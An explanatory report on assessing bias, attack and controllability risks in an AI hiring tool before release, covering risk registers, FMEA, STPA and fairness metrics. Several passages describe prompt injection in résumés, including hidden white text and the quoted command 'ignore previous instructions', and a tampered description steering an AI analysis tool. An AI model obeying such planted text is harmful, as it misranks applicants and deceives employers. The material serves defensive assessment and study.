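# Assessing bias, attack and controllability risks in an AI system before deployment

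## What is a pre-deployment risk assessment, and what are the three risks?

A pre-deployment risk assessment is a structured attempt to find out what harm an AI system could do, how likely and how serious each harm would be, and what has to change before release. Engineers have long assessed machinery and medical devices in this way, and *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) proposes a procedure for AI adapted from the international standards for those two fields. For a system that helps to decide about people, three risks need particular attention. The system may treat some groups worse than others. Someone may attack it or use it for a purpose it wasn't designed for. The people in charge may be unable to understand, correct or stop it.

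### Terms and a running example

A model is a trained program that turns an input into an output, such as a document into a score. An AI system is the model together with its data, its instructions, the tools it can call, the interface and the people who use it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines an AI system more narrowly, as a machine that infers outputs from inputs, and does not include the users. The wider definition is more useful for assessment because a bad output often causes harm only when a person acts on it.

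The provider builds or sells the system, and the deployer uses it. These are often different companies, and they may disagree about who is responsible for a harm. Workday, which sells human-resources software, must face a California lawsuit alleging that its product unlawfully screened out job applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

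Intended use means the purpose, users and conditions the provider states for the system. Under the AI Act, those statements include sales material as well as instructions, so a claim in a brochure can widen what the provider has to assess. Foreseeable misuse is use outside those limits that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or known abuse.

Risk means a possible harm, described by how likely it is and how severe it would be. The AI Act and the product-safety standards use this definition, but the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public bodies, defines a risk as a future event that affects the organisation's own objectives. The difference matters in hiring, because wrongly rejecting an applicant harms the applicant but may not affect the employer's objectives. The toolkit makes up for this by including fairness among the categories that teams must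 consider. A control is any measure that lowers a risk, such as a design change, a human check or a ban on some uses. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A large employer receives 10,000 job applications a year, 8,000 from the majority group A and 2,000 from a minority group B. It buys a tool that uses a language model to read every application and recommend a shortlist. Recruiters make the final choice. Each year, 100 of the applications contain text that the applicant inserted to manipulate the model.

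### Bias, attack and weak control

Bias is a systematic difference in outcomes or errors between groups that unjustifiably disadvantages one of them. It can arise without anyone intending it. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), citing five people familiar with the work, reports that a team at Amazon began building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 it was clear that the ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (Recruiter, 2018) traces the cause to the training data, which consisted of ten years of CVs, most of them from men.

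An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail, leak information or serve the attacker. Planted text like that in the running example also appears in real résumés. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ for text that a machine can extract but a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. Their detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%, which they regard as a lower bound. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text was professional content, such as lists of skills or invented experience. The rest contained commands to the model, like "ignore previous instructions".

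Strictly, prompt injection is text planted so that a language model treats it as an instruction, so only the commands qualify. Zhang and colleagues use the term for both kinds of planted text. If the employer's 100 planted texts split in the same proportions as theirs, between four and ten would contain a command. Either kind may help the applicant. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which planted self-promotion raised a résumé's ranking when candidates were of similar quality and few of them tried it. The advantage collapsed once many did, but one applicant in a hundred is still few.

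Diversion occurs when someone with access to a system uses it for a purpose other than the intended one, and it requires no hidden text. For example, a manager with a valid login could use the employer's tool to choose which current staff to dismiss, although the provider had tested it only on job applicants.

Controllability is the degree to which people can understand, correct, overrule and stop a system in time to prevent harm. Amazon's case illustrates this risk too, because the company could stop its tool but could not reliably correct it. The program had learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", and in 2015 Amazon edited it to treat such terms as neutral. Amazon had given up the tool by early 2017 because it could not ensure that the program would not learn other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using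 an AI-based hiring tool*.

In the running example, the recruiters make the final decision, but their control is limited because they choose from the tool's shortlist. Unless someone reviews the rejected applications, they never see a qualified person the tool left off. Steimers and Schneider warn that a human in the loop does not automatically lower a risk and may add new ones, since people can react slowly or misread the situation.

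How each risk arises affects how to test for it. Bias can arise without ill will, so an assessor can look for it by running ordinary cases and counting the results. An attack or a diversion depends on people, whose behaviour changes, so past attacks are an unreliable guide to future ones. In one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés contained hidden text in the years to 2023, about 1.2% in 2024 and 0.67% by late 2025. They suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall. Weak controllability may do little harm by itself, but it lets other failures continue. For example, a skewed ranking that an alert recruiter could catch in the first week may instead affect all 10,000 applications.

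This grouping condenses longer lists. Steimers and Schneider, who work at a German institute for occupational safety, compiled theirs from the research literature, quality-assurance work and draft regulation, and then checked it against fatal accidents involving AI. The check exposed a gap, faulty hardware, which they added. They ended with eight sources of risk:

- fairness
- privacy
- degree of automation and control
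- complexity of the task and its environment
- transparency and explainability
- security
- system hardware
- technological maturity

Bias corresponds to the first entry and attack to security. Controllability draws on both automation, which Steimers and Schneider classify as an ethical matter, and explainability, which they classify as a matter of reliability. Diversion has no entry, but it comes up earlier in their procedure, when the assessor sets out the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse.

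No single list has become standard since. In *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) compare the eight sources with three other classifications. All four include security and either discrimination or fairness. Only one lists control by name. Another puts it under automation, and a third has only the broader heading of human-computer interaction. The fourth is from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and its closest headings are transparency and accountability. One of the classifications lists thirteen systemic risks, including warfare and damage to democracy, which an employer could hardly assess for a hiring tool. Irigoyen and colleagues also find that many current methods remain theoretical or tied to one field, and that researchers often study one risk in isolation. Studying risks in isolation is a practical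 weakness because a control for one can make another worse.

### Four steps and what they leave on paper

Steimers and Schneider use "assessment" only for finding and estimating risks, and treat judging and remedying them as later stages. In practice, the work forms a sequence of four steps, each of which adds to the same document. This is usually a risk register, a table with one row for each risk.

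The team first identifies the risks by writing down the intended use and its limits, then listing what could go wrong, how, and for whom. The UK government advises teams to collect as many scenarios as possible, however unlikely they seem. One row in the employer's register might describe an applicant hiding text in a résumé, the model ranking it higher, and a better-qualified applicant losing an interview.

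In the analysis step, the team then estimates likelihood and severity for each row and notes how uncertain the estimates are. Steimers and Schneider split likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the harmful event, and the chance that someone can still avoid or limit the damage. Teams that follow the UK toolkit score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. They have to be careful about which event they are scoring. With 100 planted texts a year, an attempt is almost certain and scores 5 for likelihood. The likelihood that an attempt gets the wrong person onto the shortlist has to be scored separately, and the employer needs a test to estimate it. Some rows will not get a number, and NIST's *Measure*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that teams record the risks they will not measure and justify the omission.

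The third step is to decide whether each risk is acceptable, with a named person responsible for the decision. Steimers and Schneider have the team set the limit of acceptable risk at the start of the process, which makes it harder to move the limit later to suit the findings. The UK toolkit calls this limit "risk appetite" and describes defining it as the most challenging part of the exercise. Ideally, a department's board signs it off. According to Steimers and Schneider, what people will tolerate depends on several factors, including the extent of the damage, the benefit, the cost and whether those exposed accept the risk voluntarily. Job applicants did not choose the tool, and most of its benefit goes to the employer.

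In the fourth step, control, the team adds an action and an owner to the row, then re-estimates the residual risk. The standards behind Steimers and Schneider's procedure call for a safe design if possible, then safeguards, with information for users as the last resort. The team also has to assess the controls. For example, an employer might automatically reject every application that a detector flags for hidden text. When the detector that Zhang and colleagues used for their count flagged a résumé, it was right about 86% of the time, so at that rate roughly one in seven rejected applicants would have done nothing wrong. In one dataset, flags were also somewhat more common for applicants in Asia (1.29%) than in North America (1.01%), though Zhang and colleagues advise caution about this gap. Even so, a security measure could become a source of bias, and separate teams with separate registers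 could easily miss it.

### Why before release, and why the whole system

Some harms can't be undone. If the employer discovers after a year that the ranking was faulty, the jobs have already gone to other people. Software also repeats its mistakes across many cases. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) points out that a fleet of vehicles sharing a faulty decision program causes more harm than one bad driver.

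A design is easiest to change early. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a robot arm that must not reach for a human. Recognising people is hard for a machine because they vary so much in shape, clothing and posture. Designers can reach the same goal with a much easier task by requiring the arm to grip only certain workpieces, which they can specify completely. Making that change after release could mean rebuilding the product, which pushes the provider towards safeguards and warnings instead. Even after an early assessment, the UK toolkit points out, an AI system keeps changing and has no final version to check, so teams have to reassess when the model, the data or the use changes.

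The system should be assessed as well as the model, partly because experiments show that a model with little bias in a simple test can show more in a realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, to screen candidates whose details differed only in signs of race or gender, and told the models not to discriminate. The models showed minimal bias in a simple set-up. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, the same models produced differences in interview rates of up to 12%, favouring Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, so the 12% figure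 does not predict the bias of a tool built today.

Other parts of the system can also affect a result. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists prompts, document retrieval, tool interfaces and user workflows among the things that shape a model's behaviour, and notes that an outside supplier may update the model without the system owner having any say. A change of setting alone can also affect the result. Steimers and Schneider point out that software designed to identify people in photographs on social networks may not recognise workers in protective equipment.

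*Safe for Whom?* (2025) calls tests of the model alone valuable baselines, but notes that benchmark scores often fail to predict how a deployed system performs. An assessor of the hiring tool could start with the model's existing test results, but would then have to test the version recruiters will use, with the employer's own job descriptions, instructions and shortlist rules.

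## How do assessors find what could go wrong, and for whom?

An assessor can only test the hiring tool for harms that somebody has thought of. In the identification step, the team therefore describes the system, lists the people it affects, and then searches for possible harms using several methods, because each tends to miss some.

### Describing the system and the people around it

*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) divides a system into six parts, each of which can bring its own risks. The use case is the general domain, such as hiring and promotion. The use is the specific problem, such as analysing videos of job interviews. The context covers who operates the system and who receives its output. The other three parts are the training data, the model and the prompt, which is everything the model receives as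 input. In the employer's tool, the prompt includes text written by applicants, who could plant instructions in it.

Piorkowski and colleagues point out that no single person is likely to know how the whole system was developed, and that a company that licenses a model often can't find out how the supplier trained it. The assessor therefore has to talk to several people, and should write down what the supplier won't disclose.

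Assessors can also follow one job application through the system. The applicant uploads a file, and software extracts the text and adds the job description and the employer's instructions. The model returns a recommendation, and a recruiter sees the shortlist. At each step, the assessor notes who can change the data and who can see it. These notes would show where an applicant could insert hidden text.

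The description should also state the limits of the intended use. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) calls these limits the "operational design domain", a term from automated driving. Khlaaf argues that without them, nobody can evaluate the safety of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible uses. The hiring tool might be limited to English-language applications for office jobs in one country, with trained recruiters making the choice.

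Assessors next list the people the system could harm, including those who never use it. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most of them harmed people or organisations that had not directly and intentionally interacted with the system. An earlier analysis of 639 incident reports, by Velázquez and colleagues, found the opposite. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which people often use to harm others, for example with faked videos. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their reports, while Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand, so the methods may explain part of the gap. For a hiring tool, the list should include the applicants, who have the most to lose but never operate the tool, and the referees named in their résumés.

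### Checklists and past incidents

The quickest search is to go through a published list of risks. The largest collection is probably the one that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and have since extended. By March 2025 it held 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications. Users can filter it in two ways:

- The causal taxonomy sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether they arise before or after deployment.
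- The domain taxonomy sorts them by subject, with seven domains, such as discrimination and toxicity, divided into 24 subdomains.

An assessor can combine the two, for example to separate deliberate discrimination from the accidental kind.

The repository also shows how much a single list leaves out. On average, the source documents mention 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none mentions all of them. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents, security weaknesses and attacks in 37%, and overreliance on AI in 32%. A team that picked one of these documents at random would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of getting no reminder to check whether recruiters trust the tool too much. These figures measure how often writers mention a risk, which may differ widely from how often it causes harm.

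Specialised lists leave out more. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a large collection of incidents with a well-known list of security weaknesses in language-model applications. More than a third of the labelled incidents, 2,394 in all, fell outside the list, among them hiring tools that discriminate. The list is meant to cover only weaknesses in language models, so a security team that used nothing else would miss the employer's bias problem. Even with a complete list, assessors would still have most of their work to do. Piorkowski and colleagues note that taxonomies give little guidance on which risks apply to a particular use, and Khlaaf adds that they don't explain how to find the listed harms in an actual system.

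Records of past incidents are more concrete. Li and colleagues used incidents from two public databases, which led them to add a harm they had not found in earlier literature: AI-generated material that floods places meant for human work, such as magazine submissions and job application portals. An employer that receives 10,000 applications a year might well want to include this harm in its risk register.

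However, finding no relevant incidents in either database is weak evidence of safety. Both define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly rarely appear. If group B faced a slight disadvantage spread over thousands of applications, there would be no single event to report. Li and colleagues also warn that sensational cases may be overreported, while companies have little reason to publish problems they find during development, and employees may hide their unauthorised use of AI.

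Social media is another record of harm, but it also has gaps. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a classification of harms from comments on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Its authors expect the classification to underrepresent harms to older adults, women and people who don't speak English.

### Analysing the parts and the whole

Lists and records start from what others have noticed. Two methods from safety engineering start from the system itself.

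In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team goes through a system part by part, or step by step, and writes down what each part is supposed to do, how it could fail, the effect and cause of each failure, and how anyone would notice it. The team also scores the failures so they can be ranked. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a text-to-image system and sorted failures by whether a function was lost, worked only partly, did too much or did something unintended. The same categories work for the hiring tool's text extraction, which could extract nothing, skip the second column of a résumé, pick up text that no person can see, or scramble the dates.

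Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI. The method comes from hardware engineering, where parts break at random and engineers know roughly how often. Software failures are systematic, so the same design flaw keeps causing the same failure until someone changes the design. More importantly, harm can occur even when no part has failed. A qualified applicant could go unseen even if the extraction works, the model ranks reasonably well and the recruiter follows the policy.

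System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) addresses that problem by treating safety as a matter of control. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted it for AI. It has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system (hazards) could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls what. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, issues control actions and receives feedback.
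3. For each control action, ask whether harm could follow if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. Any harmful case is an "unsafe control action".
4. Look for causes, such as missing feedback, a faulty component, or a controller's mistaken picture of what is going on.

Rismani and colleagues add a cause to look for in AI systems, which is that retraining, updates or wider use can outpace the existing safeguards. They also found that an AI system's place in the diagram can change. One of their three case studies was a Dutch system, still in development, to warn clinicians of sepsis in premature babies. If the hospital requires physicians to use it, the system constrains their decisions and acts as a controller, even though the clinician makes the final decision and the system seems only to advise. The employer's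 shortlisting tool is in a similar position.

### A short pass over the hiring tool

Suppose the loss to prevent is someone unfairly missing out on a job or losing one. The hazard is a decision based on a recommendation unrelated to the person's suitability. In the control diagram, the provider maintains the tool, the employer's personnel department writes its instructions, the tool recommends candidates, and recruiters invite them. Feedback runs in the opposite direction, but recruiters receive none about the people the tool leaves out.

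The control action to examine is "recommend this candidate". All the details in the table are invented.

| Finding | How the action is unsafe | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The tool fails to recommend qualified applicants, more often in group B than in group A | The instructions favour unbroken employment, and people in group B have more career gaps |
| Attack | The tool recommends a weaker applicant whose résumé contains hidden text | The software extracts invisible text, but the recruiter sees only the visible page |
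| Diversion | A manager uploads staff files, and the tool recommends whom to keep | Any login can upload any document, and the screen gives no limits on use |
| Controllability | The tool keeps making skewed recommendations after a recruiter has noticed the problem | Recruiters have no way to report errors, and only the provider can suspend the tool |

A test of the model alone would miss the bias in the first row, because the cause is in the employer's instructions.

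The pass doesn't establish that any of these things will happen. Its results also depend heavily on who draws the diagram. An analyst who included only the model and the recruiter would have missed the manager with the staff files. Rismani and colleagues therefore suggest that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, do the work and compare their lists. For deliberate attacks, security teams also use threat modelling, which starts from what an attacker wants and can reach.

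### Asking the people affected

Applicants and recruiters know things that no diagram shows, such as which groups have career gaps and why. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, gives the most detailed plan for consulting them. It is a proposal for the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, and it centres on an impact assessment called HUDERIA.

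The project team starts with a preliminary risk analysis, which determines how much consultation the project needs. It then identifies who has a stake in the system and reflects on how its own members' backgrounds limit what they notice. Next, it sets an objective for the consultation and chooses a method. During the impact assessment, the affected people check the harms the team has already found, add others, and help judge how severe each one is and plan the remedies. The team consults them again as the project changes.

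Consultation takes time and money. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The practitioners wanted to involve communities but did so only when resources allowed. One product manager described the resources needed to find the right people, explain the project to them and then get their help with brainstorming.

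The people consulted also can't report problems they can't see. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 US adults scenarios in which a fictional chatbot failed. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems the output doesn't show, such as those in how developers collect and use data. A rejected applicant might likewise suspect unfair treatment but could hardly guess that an instruction about unbroken employment caused it. The team should probably show people the instructions and the shortlist rule before asking what could go wrong.

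### Lists drafted by language models

A language model can draft a list of harms in seconds, and the drafts are often good. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a trial on an aircraft-braking example from the STPA handbook. People completed the first two steps, and a model then proposed 50 unsafe control actions. Human reviewers judged 39 of them correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 wrong. They also judged 49 of 50 causal scenarios correct and useful. The trial measured how many of the suggestions were good, but not how many important ones the model omitted. A handbook example may also be easier than a new system, since it could have been in the model's training data.

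The drafting tool can also go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and identifies hazards such as an unlogged model call or a tampered system description that steers the analysis. An assessor who gives a supplier's documents to a model is exposed to planted text in much the same way as the employer.

Asking a model to shorten the list is risky too. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that models generally rated cybersecurity risks lower than human experts did, though the gap was smaller for external threats. The study looked at how models rate risks, not how they filter them, but a team that let a model discard "minor" risks might lose some that its own experts would have kept, particularly internal ones.

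### How well do the methods work?

The text-to-image study by Rismani and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison of FMEA and STPA. They used both methods at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and use by an artist. They gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who built or evaluated such systems. Each of the six analyses then took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

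FMEA produced 47 possible failures (22, 14 and 11 at the three stages), and STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions (22, 16 and 9). Many overlapped. For example, both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team delivering its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

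The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally good. The same person led both sets of analyses, so ideas could carry over from one to the other, and the lists were not meant to be exhaustive. There was also no list of the system's true failures to check them against. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that validation is hard when the predicted failures have not yet occurred. The study supports only the narrower claim that STPA can find coordination failures that an analysis of steps and components overlooks.

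*Farsight* (2024) reports a more controlled experiment. Farsight is a program for people building applications with a language model. It shows them related incidents from the news, along with model-generated suggestions of possible uses, affected people and harms. The 42 participants, recruited at Google, first listed harms of an email summariser unaided. They then examined a program for detecting toxic text, using Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide. Finally, they listed harms of an article summariser, again unaided.

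People found an average of 2.42 more harms on their own after using Farsight than before, and 3.00 more after using the simpler version. The written guide made almost no difference (a fall of 0.14). In a second comparison, 28 participants used one of the programs and the guide on different tasks, and they listed about four more harms with the program than with the guide. That count includes harms the model wrote and the participants chose to keep, so the improvement in unaided work is better evidence that people had learned something. But the final task came in the same session, so the gain may not last.

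Finding more harms does not necessarily mean finding more likely or severe ones. Seven raters judged the 989 harms collected, with three raters assigned to each, and found no significant difference in likelihood or severity between harms from the programs and harms from the guide. But agreement among the raters was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With so little agreement, the ratings could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

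The change in how people searched may matter more than the counts. At first most participants began with technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards more of them began by asking who would use the program and for what. Farsight sometimes suggested that a personnel department might use the toxicity detector to screen job applicants, an unintended use that usually surprised people and that a search for technical faults would miss.

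No study appears to have applied all of these methods to one system and then checked the results against the harms that followed its release. No controlled study seems to have tested whether consultation finds more than a good checklist. Until such studies exist, it makes sense to combine methods that miss different problems. The employer could use one broad taxonomy, search for incidents involving hiring tools, apply STPA, and talk with recruiters and applicants from both groups.

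### Writing down a finding

"Risk of bias" is not yet a finding, because nobody could test it or fix it. A usable finding names a cause, an event, the people harmed and the evidence that would confirm it. The attack on the hiring tool might read as follows:

- Cause: the software passes invisible text from résumés to the model.
- Event: the model ranks an applicant higher because of that text, and the applicant takes a place on the shortlist.
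- Who is harmed: the better-qualified applicant who loses the interview, and the employer.
- Evidence: copies of ordinary résumés with hidden text added reach the shortlist more often than the originals do, when the team runs both through the complete tool.

Stating the cause shows who can fix the problem, in this case the people who maintain the extraction software. Naming those harmed keeps the team from thinking only of the company, as one participant in the Farsight study admitted doing at first. The evidence line should be specific enough that the result could also count against the finding. If the hidden text made no difference across many résumés, the team could reasonably lower its estimate of the risk, at least for the kinds of text it tried.

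Some findings need evidence other than the model's output. To check the controllability finding, for example, the team could give a recruiter an obviously skewed shortlist and measure how long it takes for someone to suspend the tool.

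## How is bias measured in a system that scores or selects people?

The bias finding in the employer's register predicts that the tool will miss qualified applicants more often in group B than in group A. To check this, an assessor needs applications that someone has already judged, a record of each applicant's group, and a measure of unequal treatment. Any of the three can mislead. Different measures of unequal treatment also conflict with one another, so the choice of measure can decide whether the tool passes.

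### Where bias enters

Some bias comes from data that represent a group poorly, like the mostly male CVs used to train Amazon's program. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) suggest that when face-detection software struggles with Black faces, it was probably trained mainly on pictures of White people. A developer who checks only overall accuracy can easily miss the problem, because a small group has little effect on the average.

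Bias can also come from a badly chosen target. The target, or label, is the quantity a model learns to predict, and it is often a stand-in for what the developer wants to know. No database records who would have done a job well, so the developer of a hiring model may use past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, both of which can reflect prejudice. A tool built on a general language model may have no such target, but its instructions serve a similar purpose. If they favour unbroken employment, for example, the tool uses it as a stand-in for ability.

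Leaving group membership out of the data doesn't prevent bias, because other details act as proxies for it. A job application, for example, contains the applicant's address and their own wording. In many settings an address predicts race fairly accurately, and a person's choice of words can reveal their gender or upbringing, according to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018).

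Even accurate scores can produce unequal results when one cutoff applies to groups whose scores are distributed differently. Suppose a hiring system accurately scores each candidate's chance of being qualified in both groups, and everyone on the shortlist has a score of either 90% or 60%. Of 100 shortlisted people in group A, 80 have the higher score and 20 the lower, so about 84 are qualified. Of 100 in group B, 20 have the higher score and 80 the lower, so about 66 are qualified. A recruiter would therefore find group B's shortlisted candidates weaker on average.

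### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The standard example of a bad target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm. Researchers usually have to study such products from outside, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records.

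The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and the software referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings confirmed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

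The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care over the next year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. The algorithm's cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' need for care, and an assessor who checked them only against actual costs would have passed the algorithm.

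To estimate the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a version without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is more than a real algorithm could be expected to achieve, since the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have. A second experiment is more realistic. The team trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target, and compared the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

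| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, at a moderate loss in the ability to find expensive patients.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Recruiters may also fail to correct a skewed shortlist, even if their employer counts on them to do so.

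The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This fix required recognizing that cost and need are different, but no new statistical technique.

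### The main measures, applied to one test

Suppose the employer takes 1,000 past applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Experienced recruiters judge who is qualified without seeing the tool's output, and the tool then makes its shortlist. All the numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Qualified | 400 | 60 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 320 | 48 |
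| Unqualified and shortlisted | 40 | 14 |
| Selection rate = shortlisted ÷ applicants | 45% | 31% |
| True positive rate = qualified and shortlisted ÷ qualified | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate = unqualified and shortlisted ÷ unqualified | 10% | 10% |
| Precision = qualified and shortlisted ÷ shortlisted | 89% | 77% |

The **selection-rate ratio** is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, here 31 ÷ 45, or 0.69. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so the tool fails. The rule comes from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The proposal had earlier gone to the White House for review,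 according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers can still be liable under the Civil Rights Act for practices that put one group at an unjustified disadvantage, so the ratio remains a useful warning sign.

**Equal true and false positive rates**, also called "equalised odds" or "error rate balance", mean that qualified people have the same chance of selection in both groups, and that unqualified people in one group have the same chance as unqualified people in the other. The tool meets this condition exactly.

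**Equal precision**, also known as predictive parity, requires that shortlisted people be equally likely to be qualified in both groups. The tool fails this condition because its precision differs by 12 points between the groups.

**Calibration.** This applies to scores instead of yes-or-no selections. In the form used by Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the condition for every score *s* is:

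P(qualified, given score *s* and group A) = P(qualified, given score *s* and group B)

A stricter version also requires the score to match the real proportion, so that 70% of the people who score 70% are qualified. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration, unlike most standard measures, doesn't depend on a cutoff. That makes it suitable for a tool that shows recruiters a score and leaves the decision to them. But calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision at a given cutoff, as the example with scores of 90% and 60% shows.

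**Conditional parity.** Here the assessor compares selection rates among people who are alike in some relevant respect:

P(shortlisted, given factor *x* and group A) = P(shortlisted, given factor *x* and group B)

The factor might be the job they applied for. The 1,000 applications might be for two jobs, with the tool shortlisting 60% of applicants for the first and 20% for the second, whatever their group. If 500 people in group A but only 55 in group B applied for the first job, the overall shortlisting rates would be 45% for group A and 31% for group B. The difference would then reflect which jobs each group applied for. But the choice of factor can also hide bias. If the assessor compared only people with similar career gaps, an instruction that penalises career gaps would look harmless, even though it mostly harms group B.

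### Why the measures conflict

A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, made this conflict widely known. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

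Chouldechova explained why with an equation that connects the measures. Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that is truly positive (qualified, in the hiring example):

false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true positive rate

If two groups have equal precision but different base rates, they can't have the same true and false positive rates. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal precision, the false positive rate divided by the true positive rate has to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Moving the cutoff won't remove this imbalance as long as precision stays equal.

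The hiring test has the same conflict in reverse, with equal error rates but unequal precision. To raise group B's precision to 89% while still finding 48 of its 60 qualified people, the tool would have to shortlist only 6 unqualified people from group B instead of 14. The false positive rates would then be unequal, at about 4% in group B and 10% in group A. The selection-rate ratio would also worsen, from 0.69 to 0.60.

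Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, in the stricter sense.
- Truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.
- Truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.

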